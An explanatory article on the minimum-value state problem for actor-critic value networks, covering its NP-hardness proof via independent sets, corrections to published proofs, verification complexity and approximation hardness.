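# Finding the state a neural network policy values least: why it is NP-hard and how to search anyway

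## What a minimum-value state is and why people search for one

Some neural networks predict how well an agent will do from a given situation. The minimum-value state problem is to find the situation with the lowest prediction. Velasquez, Alkhouri and colleagues (2022), in *The Minimum Value State Problem in Actor-Critic Networks*, introduced the problem for programs that play board games. They proved that it is NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast method is likely to solve every case, and proposed a practical way to search for the state anyway.

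### States, returns and value networks

The problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A state is a full description of the situation the agent faces, in the form of a vector of numbers. In tic-tac-toe, eighteen numbers are enough: nine that hold a 1 wherever a cross stands and a 0 elsewhere, and nine more that do the same for noughts. Suppose the agent plays crosses and has to move in this state:

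```
X  X  .
O  O  .
.  O  X
```

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its moves. It may assign one move to each state or give each move a probability. A reward is a number the environment gives the agent after a move. Here the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The return from a state is the total reward the agent actually collects from there onward. A cross in the top right completes a row, so the return is 1. Against an opponent who makes no mistakes, a cross in the middle right blocks the noughts and leads to a draw, for a return of 0, while a cross in the bottom left lets the opponent complete the middle row, for a return of −1.

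The value of a state is the return the agent can expect on average under its policy. If the policy plays the three moves above with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.3. A policy that always took the win would have a value of 1 on the same board, so a value describes the player as well as the position. (Many training methods also discount, which means that they shrink a reward by a constant factor for every step of delay.)

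Go has far too many possible continuations for anyone to work out values this way, so developers train a network to predict the values instead. A value network is any network, or part of one, that takes a state and predicts the return. An actor-critic network has two outputs, one that chooses actions (the actor) and one that predicts the return (the critic). Velasquez and colleagues trained theirs on games the agent played against itself. They labeled the winner's final state 1 and the loser's −1, passed discounted versions of those labels back to earlier states, and fitted the network to the result. A program that looks several moves ahead can then use the value output to judge a position without playing the game to the end.

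### The problem and what a solution is good for

The minimum-value state problem is to find, for a network with fixed weights, a state s in the set of allowed states S that makes the network's value output v(s) as low as possible. Training instead takes the states as given and adjusts the weights. Velasquez and colleagues define the problem for networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, z) for an input z.

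The search depends heavily on S. Eighteen zeros and ones can form 262,144 different vectors, but most of them don't describe a tic-tac-toe board. Only 3,139 have at most one mark per square and equal numbers of crosses and noughts, as the rules require when crosses moved first and are to move again. A computer can run the network on all 3,139 and keep the lowest value. This quickly becomes impractical as boards grow. Each point of a seven-by-seven Go board can be black, white or empty, which gives about 2.4 × 10²³ arrangements before the rules remove any. A machine that evaluated a billion of them per second would need millions of years.

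Velasquez and colleagues had two uses in mind. The first is to measure how robust a policy is. A win rate from the standard opening reflects the positions that the agent usually meets, whereas the minimum of v is a worst-case figure over every position in S. The second is to flag a state as suspect when its predicted value falls below some threshold. A low prediction may be wrong, or it may be accurate because the position is lost, so a state that the search returns needs separate checking.

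The other use is to supply training positions. An agent that always starts from an empty board gets little practice in positions to which its network gives very low values. Velasquez and colleagues therefore started some training games from generated low-value states and used those games to train a second network to work alongside the first.

For training, any state with a reasonably low value is good enough, and it hardly matters if a lower one exists. A robustness claim such as "the predicted return never drops below −0.4" requires a much more thorough search, because a single overlooked state can make it false.

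### How the search differs from perturbing an observation

Most early work on attacking trained policies studied a different problem. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made small changes to the images received by policies that played four Atari games. Their main tool was the fast gradient sign method, which works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would weaken the policy's preference for its top-ranked action, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. A change that small disappears when the image is stored in the usual eight-bit format. In one example from Pong, the policy chose a good action on the original image but missed the ball on the altered one.

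An attack of this kind leaves the ball where it was and gives the agent a false picture of it, whereas in a minimum-value state the agent sees the board as it really is. The attack also starts from a particular observation and stays within ε of it, while the search for a minimum-value state has no starting point and ranges over all of S. The goals differ too, since Huang and colleagues wanted to change the action and Velasquez and colleagues wanted to lower the predicted return.

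One could still use the gradient, the vector of slopes that shows how v changes as each input changes, to adjust the inputs and lower v. But a board entry must be 0 or 1, and a gradient step might leave 0.37 of a cross in one corner. Rounding the numbers afterward might put a cross and a nought on the same square or, in checkers, give a side a thirteenth piece when it can have at most 12. Velasquez and colleagues gave this as their reason for using integer programming, a family of methods that minimize a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some or all of the variables restricted to whole numbers. Many rules of board games fit that form directly. In checkers, all the entries for one side's men and kings must sum to at most 12. The four entries for each square (each side's men and each side's kings) must sum to at most 1, so that two pieces can't share a square.

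It is easy to make mistakes when writing those rules. Velasquez and colleagues, for example, say that a valid chess position has no more than two knights per player, but under the ordinary rules a pawn that reaches the far end of the board may become a third knight. A search that used their rule would skip legal positions and might miss the one with the lowest value.

### Polynomial time, P and NP

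Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A "problem" here means a whole family of inputs, such as ReLU networks of every size, so a hardness result is never about one particular network. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a constant times some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. When n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

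P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku as an illustration. The solution may take a long time to find, but checking a completed grid takes seconds. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are equal.

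*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy because it takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

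Now suppose someone has a program that takes a network of people and finds 300 of whom no two are linked. That program could also solve the Facebook problem. We would build a new network that links two people exactly when they are not friends on Facebook, then run the program on it. Any 300 people with no links between them in the new network are all friends on Facebook. This is a reduction, a fast translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second solves the first. If the Facebook problem is hard, the no-links problem must be hard too, because a fast method for the no-links problem would give a fast method for the Facebook problem.

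A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions, each of which names three variables and a value, true or false, for each. A condition is met if at least one of its variables has the named value, and the question is whether any assignment meets every condition. A new problem can be shown to be NP-hard by reducing a known NP-hard problem to it. Velasquez and colleagues did this using the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked.

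A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would prove that P equals NP. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the confidence at 96%. The question was still open in early December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this result does not provide a technique for proving P ≠ NP itself.

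"NP-hard" is a weaker claim than "takes exponential time", though people often treat the two as the same. For years many results relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any such exponential but faster than any polynomial, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also doesn't help in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions to be satisfied), and no computer's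 memory can hold an input that large.

### Finding a minimum and answering a threshold question

The minimum-value state problem is described in the theorem as NP-hard rather than NP-complete because its answer is a state, and NP contains only yes-or-no questions. A related threshold question does belong to NP: given a network, a set of allowed board states and a number t, is there an allowed state s with v(s) ≤ t? If the answer is yes, such a state proves it, because anyone can check that the state obeys the rules, run the network once and compare the output with t.

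Anyone who can find the minimum can answer the threshold question. Repeating the threshold question with different values of t also finds the minimum, to within a chosen precision. If predictions lie between −1 and 1, asking with t = 0, and next with t = −0.5 or 0.5 depending on the answer, halves the remaining range each time. Twenty questions narrow the lowest value to within two millionths. Further questions that fix one square at a time ("is there still such a state with a cross in the top-left corner?") recover a board whose value is that close to the minimum. A fast method for either version would therefore give a fast method for the other, up to the chosen precision.

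A state with v(s) = −0.9 is proof that the minimum is −0.9 or lower. To prove that −0.9 *is* the minimum, one must also show that no allowed state has a lower value, and there is no known type of proof for this that is always short and quick to check.

### Computing the best possible value is another problem

In reinforcement learning, "the value of a state" can also mean its optimal value, which is the expected return under the best possible policy. The tic-tac-toe board above has an optimal value of 1, whatever the agent's own policy does. Finding this value requires reasoning about the rules of the environment, but not a trained network.

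In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) built environments that encode 3-SAT. They proved that computing the optimal value in these environments is NP-complete, even though very shallow circuits can compute the environments' rules. They distinguish this result from older work on how hard it is to find the best decisions, including Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987).

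In those environments, the optimal value is already hard to compute at a single state. A value network can predict the value v(s) of any state in one pass, though the prediction may be inaccurate. The minimum-value state problem is hard because so many states could have the lowest prediction.

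## Proof that finding the minimum-value state is NP-hard

Velasquez and colleagues convert any graph into a small ReLU network whose lowest output determines the size of the graph's largest independent set. Finding that size is known to be NP-hard, so finding the lowest output is too. One step of the published proof is wrong, but a short correction fixes it and the theorem still holds.

### Independent sets

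A graph consists of vertices and edges that join some pairs of them. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and α is the size of the largest one. In the Facebook example, the people are vertices and the links are edges, so 300 people with no links between them form an independent set of size 300.

A reduction from 3-SAT shows why large independent sets are hard to find. Given a 3-SAT problem with m conditions, we draw a triangle for each condition. Each vertex of the triangle stands for one of the condition's three variables and is labeled with the value of that variable that satisfies the condition. We then add an edge between any two vertices that give the same variable opposite values.

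If some assignment meets every condition, each triangle has at least one vertex that agrees with the assignment. Picking one such vertex per triangle gives an independent set of size m, because vertices that agree with the same assignment never contradict each other. Conversely, an independent set can hold at most one vertex of any triangle, so a set of size m holds exactly one from each. Those m vertices don't contradict each other, so some assignment agrees with all of them and therefore meets every condition. Any variable that appears in none of them can take either value. A fast method for finding largest independent sets would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

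### From a graph to a value network

Take a graph with n vertices. The network has one input sᵢ between 0 and 1 for each vertex i, and a single hidden layer with two kinds of ReLU:

- For each vertex i, a vertex unit computes max(0, sᵢ − 1/2). Its output weight is −1.
- For each edge between i and j, an edge unit computes max(0, sᵢ + sⱼ − 1). Its output weight is n.

The value output is the weighted sum of all of them:

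f(s) = −Σ max(0, sᵢ − 1/2) + n Σ max(0, sᵢ + sⱼ − 1)

The first sum runs over the vertices and the second over the edges. Setting sᵢ to 1 means choosing vertex i, which lowers the output by 1/2. Choosing both ends of an edge adds n, which is more than the 1 subtracted for the two vertices.

A graph with m edges gives a network with n + m hidden units, and a program can write down all the weights in polynomial time. The output that chooses actions can be anything, because it does not affect f. Velasquez and colleagues allow a final function after the sum and assume only that it never decreases. This function should be strictly increasing, like tanh, because one with flat stretches could give different sums the same value.

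The minimum-value state problem takes any ReLU network as input, so the proof holds even though nobody trained this network and its output doesn't predict the return in any game.

### A five-vertex example

In a ring of five vertices, numbered 1 to 5 in order, an edge joins each vertex to its two neighbors. Vertices 1 and 3 form an independent set. Any three vertices include two neighbors, so no independent set is larger and α = 2. The network for this graph has five inputs, five vertex units and five edge units, and each edge unit has an output weight of 5.

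| State s | Vertex units add | Edge units add | f(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | −1.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| (0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2) | −0.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The lowest value in the table is −1, which equals −α/2. Adding vertex 5 to the set {1, 3} subtracts another 1/2 but activates the unit for the edge between 5 and 1. Intermediate inputs don't help either, because at 0.5 the vertex units are off, and at 0.6 every edge unit is on.

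### Why the minimum is always −α/2

One half of the proof shows that the minimum value is at most −α/2. In one state, the α vertices of a largest independent set have input 1 and all other vertices have input 0. Each vertex with input 1 contributes −1/2. No edge joins two of these vertices, so every edge sum is at most 1 and every edge unit outputs 0. This state therefore has value −α/2.

We must also show that no state does better, including states with fractional entries. Let s be any state, and let H be the set of vertices whose inputs are above 1/2. For each vertex i in H, let xᵢ = sᵢ − 1/2, so 0 < xᵢ ≤ 1/2.

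Vertex units outside H output 0. For an edge with both ends in H, the edge unit outputs sᵢ + sⱼ − 1, which is the same as xᵢ + xⱼ. All other edge units add zero or more to f, so leaving them out gives a lower bound:

f(s) ≥ −Σ xᵢ + n Σ (xᵢ + xⱼ)

Here the first sum runs over the vertices in H and the second over the edges with both ends in H. Now collect the terms that belong to each vertex. If vertex i has dᵢ neighbors in H, then xᵢ appears in dᵢ of the edge terms, and the bound becomes

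f(s) ≥ Σ (n dᵢ − 1) xᵢ

A vertex with at least one neighbor in H has a coefficient of n − 1 or more, so it contributes at least 0. Let I be the set of the remaining vertices of H, which have no neighbor in H. No edge joins two members of I, so I is an independent set and has at most α members. Each of the |I| vertices in I contributes −xᵢ, which is at least −1/2, so f(s) ≥ −|I|/2 ≥ −α/2. This completes the proof.

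The last row of the table gives an example of the argument. H is {1, 3, 4}, with x-values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Vertices 3 and 4 are neighbors, so together they contribute 4 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.2 = 2. Vertex 1 has no neighbor in H and contributes −0.4. The edge units left out of the bound add 2, for a total of 3.6.

The argument also shows which states reach the minimum. For f(s) to equal −α/2, no two vertices of H can be neighbors, I must have exactly α members, and each member must have an input of exactly 1. Every other vertex j has a neighbor in I, because otherwise adding j to I would give a larger independent set. The unit for the edge between j and that neighbor outputs 1 + sⱼ − 1 = sⱼ, so sⱼ must be 0. The states of minimum value are therefore exactly the 0/1 vectors that mark largest independent sets. The five-vertex ring has five such states.

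So the minimum is the same, and finding it is just as hard, whether S contains every vector with entries between 0 and 1 or only vectors of zeros and ones, as in a board game. Setting the members of I to 1 and everything else to 0 turns any fractional state into a 0/1 state that is at least as good. In the last row of the table, this gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), with a value of −0.5. Rounding each entry to the nearer of 0 and 1 would not be safe, because it would choose both 3 and 4.

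The edge weight n is larger than necessary. With a weight of 1, the coefficient dᵢ − 1 would still be zero or more for every vertex with a neighbor in H, and the minimum would still be −α/2, so the problem's hardness does not depend on large weights.

### The gap in the published proof

Velasquez and colleagues build the same network and state for a largest independent set, but they assert without proof that this state has the lowest possible value. Their argument then depends on the converse, in which they start from a minimum-value state and try to recover an independent set.

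They first argue, correctly, that no edge sum can exceed 1 at the minimum. If sᵢ + sⱼ = 1 + δ for some δ > 0, lowering sᵢ by δ reduces the edge term by nδ, raises the vertex term by at most δ, and raises no other edge term, so f falls whenever n ≥ 2. But they then conclude that every edge sum is exactly 1, with one endpoint equal to 1.

A triangle is a counterexample to this. Its largest independent set has one vertex, so the minimum is −1/2, and the state (1, 0, 0) reaches it. In that state, the edge between the second and third vertices has a sum of 0. No state of the triangle fits the published description, because all three edge sums equal 1 only when every input is 1/2, and f is 0 there, which is above the minimum.

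The mistake matters because the description can be true only of bipartite graphs, whose vertices split into two groups with every edge running from one group to the other. Standard matching algorithms find a largest independent set in these graphs in polynomial time, so a proof that covered only them would not establish NP-hardness.

Three of the same researchers, Alkhouri, Atia and Velasquez, had published the network earlier in 2022 in *A Differentiable Approach to Combinatorial Optimization using Dataless Neural Networks*. There they treat the sᵢ as trainable weights and use gradient descent to look for large independent sets. They correctly state that the minimum is −k/2 exactly when the largest independent set has k vertices, but their argument for the converse has a similar gap. They claim that at the minimum every vertex has a neighbor with the value 1. This is false for a graph with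 two vertices and one edge, because at the minimum (1, 0) the first vertex's only neighbor has the value 0.

Alkhouri and colleagues get the independent set by keeping every vertex whose value passes some threshold above 0. The corrected proof justifies this for any threshold up to 1 at an exact minimum, where every vertex has value 0 or 1. It doesn't guarantee that the method works when the search stops short of the minimum.

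### The threshold question is NP-complete

A graph has an independent set of k or more vertices exactly when some state has f(s) ≤ −k/2. For example, a social network contains 300 people with no links between them exactly when the minimum of f is −150 or lower. Because the independent set problem is NP-hard, deciding whether the minimum of f is at or below a given threshold is also NP-hard, even for neural networks with one hidden layer.

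The problem is also in NP. For boards of zeros and ones, the board itself is the short proof. Inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1 need more care, because a proof's length must be at most polynomial in the size of the problem, and the state's entries might have too many digits to fit that limit.

This difficulty came up in work on verification, which asks whether a network can ever produce a forbidden output. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proposed using the input as the proof and running the network to check it. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out that this argument doesn't limit the number of digits in the input. They replaced the input with a list of whether each ReLU is active (passes its input through) or inactive (outputs 0).

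Such a list has one bit per ReLU, and fixing those bits makes the network linear. Let z be a ReLU's input and r its output. The checker adds the constraints z ≥ 0 and r = z if the list marks the ReLU as active, and z ≤ 0 and r = 0 if it marks it as inactive. Together with the limits on s and the condition v(s) ≤ t, these constraints form a linear program, a problem with linear constraints and no whole-number restrictions, which can be solved in polynomial time. Any state that meets the threshold has some pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, so if the answer is "yes", at least one list passes the check.

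For the five-vertex ring with t = −1, one valid list marks the units for vertices 1 and 3 as active and the other eight units as inactive. The value is then (1/2 − s₁) + (1/2 − s₃), which is −1 or lower only if s₁ and s₃ are both 1. Because the edge units are inactive, each edge sum is at most 1, so the other three inputs must be 0. The linear program therefore has only one solution, (1, 0, 1, 0, 0).

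The original idea of using the input also works. A linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one with a polynomial number of digits. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), an expanded version of their earlier paper, uses this fact to supply the missing bound. The threshold question is therefore in NP, and since it is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete.

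### Why negative output weights matter

Only the vertex units in the network f have negative output weights. Without negative output weights, the minimum of a one-hidden-layer network over the continuous inputs is easy to find.

The reason is that the output is a convex function of s, meaning that the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Each ReLU in a single hidden layer computes a convex function of s, and a sum of convex functions with weights of zero or more is also convex. A linear program can therefore minimize the output. It gives each ReLU a variable r with r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, where z is the ReLU's input, and minimizes the weighted sum of these variables. Where r has a positive weight, minimizing the sum lowers r to max(0, z), so the program finds the true minimum.

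*Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2016) extends the idea to deeper networks. The output stays convex if the weights between hidden layers, and from the last hidden layer to the output, are nonnegative. Weights directly from the input can have any sign. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira, 2026) proves that a linear program gives the exact minimum of such a network when each input can vary independently between two limits. The program can set a unit's output too high but never too low, and because the weights are nonnegative, setting it too high can't lower the final output.

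A negative weight reverses this. In f, setting r too high for a vertex unit lowers the output, so without a limit on r the program's output would have no lower bound. Liu and colleagues also cap each r, which keeps the answer finite, though it may still be too low. They trained an ordinary ReLU network and an input-convex one to approximate x² between −2 and 2, each with two hidden layers of four units. They then fixed the input at a series of values and solved the linear program for the lowest output it allowed at each. This minimum matched the input-convex network's true output at every value but fell well below the ordinary network's.

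Liu and colleagues note that input-convex networks can fit data well only if the relationship between inputs and outputs is roughly convex. An input-convex value network would make the continuous search easy, but its predictions might be worse.

Convexity doesn't make the search easy for board games either, because their states have to be whole numbers. Consider the network

g(s) = Σ max(0, 1 − sᵢ) + n Σ max(0, sᵢ + sⱼ − 1)

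with the first sum over vertices and the second over edges. All its output weights are positive, so g is convex. Over vectors of zeros and ones, its minimum is n − α, since every vertex left out of the set costs 1 and choosing both ends of an edge never pays. Finding this minimum is as hard as finding α. For the five-vertex ring, the lowest 0/1 value is 3, but a linear program over the continuous inputs would return 2.5, at the state where every entry is 1/2. On boards, then, the whole-number restriction can make the problem hard even without any negative weights.

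At the other extreme, where all output weights are negative, minimization is hard even with continuous inputs. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a simple example in a remark, based on Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Two ReLUs per edge compute max(0, sᵢ − sⱼ) + max(0, sⱼ − sᵢ), which is the distance between sᵢ and sⱼ. The largest possible total of these distances is the size of the largest cut. With the other inputs fixed, the total is convex in each input, so moving that input to the better of 0 and 1 never lowers the total. Giving every ReLU an output weight of −1 turns this into a minimization. For the five-vertex ring, the minimum is −4, and (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) again reaches it.

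### Earlier proofs for network verification

The 2022 theorem followed several years of work on verification. Verification means deciding whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. If the input constraints describe S and the output constraint is v(s) ≤ t, this is the threshold question.

Katz and colleagues were the first to prove that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, by reducing 3-SAT to it. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each condition becomes the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where each q is the input if the condition names the value true and 1 minus the input if it names false. The expression equals 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up these expressions, and the output constraint requires the total to equal the number of conditions.

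This works if every input is 0 or 1, but linear constraints can't exclude the values in between. Katz and colleagues therefore added a test meant to keep each input x within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. It requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange showed that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. An input of 1/2, for example, gives 0. If all inputs are 1/2, each condition has q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 3/2 and its expression equals 1. The network's output then indicates a solution for every formula, including those that have none.

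Sälzer and Lange replaced the test with the requirement that max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) equal 1/2. This sum is the distance from x to 1/2, so only 0 and 1 pass. Katz and colleagues repaired this part of the proof differently in an extended version of their paper, but that version still lacked the bound on the number of digits.

Sälzer and Lange also proved that verification is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their construction combines the two parts of the earlier proof into a single sum. With the signs reversed, it reads

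v(s) = −Σ |sᵢ − 1/2| + Σ max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

where the first sum runs over the n variables, the second over the conditions, and two ReLUs compute each distance |sᵢ − 1/2|. With inputs between 0 and 1, v can't fall below −n/2. It reaches −n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds, which is possible exactly when the formula has a solution. So the minimum-value state problem was in effect already known to be NP-hard a year before Velasquez and colleagues named it. Their reduction adds a direct link between the minimum and α, so that results on how hard it is to approximate α carry over as well.

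Sälzer and Lange found that the hardness doesn't depend on carefully chosen weights. For any positive numbers c and d, verification remains NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are each −c, 0 or d, though their proof of this uses more layers.

Later work removed the limits on the inputs. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a one-hidden-layer network has a positive output for some real input. The reduction starts from a version of the cut problem in which edges can have negative weights. Reversing the signs of the output weights turns the question about positive outputs into whether the value ever falls below 0.

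Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, asked whether a small number of inputs makes this question easier. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each, so a program can check the regions one by one. For a fixed number of layers, this takes time that is a power of the network's size, with an exponent that grows with the number of inputs. They gave evidence that no algorithm can avoid such growth. Their more precise lower bounds on running time assume the exponential-time hypothesis. OpenAI disproved this hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so those bounds no longer have support.

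## What NP-hardness rules out, and which restrictions make the problem easier

Unless P = NP, no algorithm finds the minimum-value state of every ReLU network in polynomial time. This does not rule out an exact algorithm that is slow on some networks, or a polynomial-time algorithm that is exact on a restricted class of networks.

No proof that P equals NP, or that it doesn't, has appeared, although Basu and Sabin reported rumors that AI models had found mathematical results too dangerous to publish. Maier's *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026) described a public attempt to settle the question, in which 117 AI agents had produced 457 computer-checked lemmas within about twenty hours. Maier saw no sign that they had brought an answer closer.

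Finding the lowest-valued state remains hard in the worst case under most of the relaxations researchers have studied. These relaxations include accepting an approximate answer and excluding networks with many inputs, great width or carefully chosen weights. If they made the problem easy, the theorem would matter less in practice, because an approximate answer might be enough and real networks might lack those features.

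### Approximate answers

Finding a state that is only half as low as the lowest one, or even a tenth as low, is also NP-hard, as the independent-set network f from the hardness proof shows.

For any state s of that network, H is, as before, the set of vertices with inputs above 1/2, and I is the set of vertices in H that have no neighbor in H. The proof showed that f(s) ≥ −|I|/2, so |I| ≥ −2f(s). Every state with a negative value therefore gives an independent set of at least −2f(s) vertices, which a program can find in one pass over the edges. In the five-vertex ring, for example, the state (0.9, 0, 0.8, 0, 0) has a value of −0.7, so I must have at least 1.4 vertices, and therefore at least two. In this case, I is {1, 3}.

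Suppose a fast algorithm always found a state s whose value f(s) was within a factor of ρ of the minimum, −α/2. Then f(s) ≤ −α/(2ρ), so the independent set for s would have at least α/ρ vertices, and the algorithm would approximate the largest independent set to within a factor of ρ. Zuckerman, building on work by Håstad, proved in 2006 that such an approximation is NP-hard for ρ = n^(1−ε) with any ε > 0. Even telling graphs with α ≥ n^0.99 from graphs with α ≤ n^0.01 is NP-hard.

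An approximation factor of n is easy to achieve, because choosing a single vertex gives a value of −1/2 and the minimum can't be below −n/2. So no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better ratio on every graph than picking one vertex at random.

But these ratios depend on where zero is. In the five-vertex ring, a single vertex has a value of −0.5 and the minimum is −1, a ratio of 2. If we subtract 100 from the output, the values become −100.5 and −101, and the ratio drops to about 1.005, even though the states and their order haven't changed. A final tanh also limits the ratio. It turns −0.5 into about −0.46 and keeps every output above −1, so a single vertex is always within a factor of 2.2 of the minimum.

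Shifting the output of f the other way makes every approximation ratio NP-hard to achieve. To test whether a graph has an independent set of k vertices, we add k/2 − 1/4 to the output. The new minimum is at most −1/4 if α ≥ k, and at least 1/4 if α ≤ k − 1. An algorithm with any multiplicative guarantee would have to return a negative value in the first case and couldn't in the second. Froese and colleagues state the general result for maximizing a ReLU network over a region with linear boundaries, which is the same problem with the signs of the output weights reversed. They also show that the problem stays hard, in a more precise sense, when the network has few inputs.

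Approximation ratios are more meaningful for a quantity with a natural zero, such as a distance. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied the size of the smallest input change that alters a network's decision, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all the entries. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this size to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of ReLUs, unless P = NP.

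For predicted values, the difference from the minimum is a better measure than the ratio, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change it. Soltanalian's construction is useful here. It is a network that counts how many conditions of a 3-SAT problem an assignment meets. As in the earlier reductions from 3-SAT, each condition has three numbers q₁, q₂ and q₃, and each q is 1 when its variable has the value the condition names. Each condition gets four ReLUs. Three compute max(0, q − 1/2), one for each q, with output weight 2/3. The fourth computes max(0, (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − 1/3), with output weight −1.

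| How many of the three q's are 1 | First three ReLUs add | Fourth ReLU adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

A condition therefore contributes 1/3 if the assignment meets it and 0 otherwise. Soltanalian proves that fractional inputs can't give a higher total, because rounding every entry to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers it. The maximum is one third of the largest number of conditions that an assignment can meet.

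By a theorem of Håstad, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems in which some assignment meets every condition from problems in which no assignment meets more than nine tenths of them. If the output weights are negated and divided by m, the minimum is −1/3 in the first case and at least −3/10 in the second. Every output then lies between −1 and 1, like the predictions of a value network for a game. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a state whose value is less than 1/30 above the minimum. Adding a final tanh reduces this difference from 1/30 to about 0.030.

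*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that approximating the minimum to within a constant difference is NP-hard even for networks with one input and four units in each hidden layer.

### Few inputs

The independent-set network has one input per vertex, so large graphs need many inputs. With few inputs and few layers, an exact search is possible because a ReLU network then has a limited number of regions and is linear within each one.

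In a network with d inputs and n units in each hidden layer, each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches between off and on at a boundary, which is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, and in general the number of regions grows like n^d. Within each region, the inputs to the next layer's ReLUs are linear functions of the state, so that layer cuts the region into at most about n^d smaller ones. A network with ℓ layers, counting the output as a layer, therefore has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists these regions layer by layer, solves a linear program in each, and takes the lowest result as the network's minimum.

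For two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, searching region by region takes up to about 10⁸ linear programs, which is feasible. With 18 inputs, as in tic-tac-toe, the bound rises to 10⁷². If the board is encoded as zeros and ones, running the network on every possible vector is much better. That takes 2^d passes for d inputs, however wide or deep the network is, or 262,144 passes for tic-tac-toe. A seven-by-seven Go board needs at least 98 inputs, so neither method is feasible there.

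The number of inputs, d, appears in the exponent of n, so the running time grows quickly as the network widens. A running time such as 2^d × n³, in which d affects only a factor multiplying a fixed power of n, would be far better. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Finding the minimum over continuous inputs is probably not fixed-parameter tractable, even with a single hidden layer. Froese and colleagues prove that it is W[1]-hard, which means that a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class W[1]. Most researchers believe that some of those problems have no such algorithm.

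The hard part of the proof was encoding a large graph in a few inputs. Froese and colleagues start from a graph whose vertices have k colors and ask whether it contains k vertices, one of each color, that are all connected to each other. Their network has k inputs, one per color, and each input is the number of a vertex of that color. The numbers come from a list in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21, so the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of vertices.

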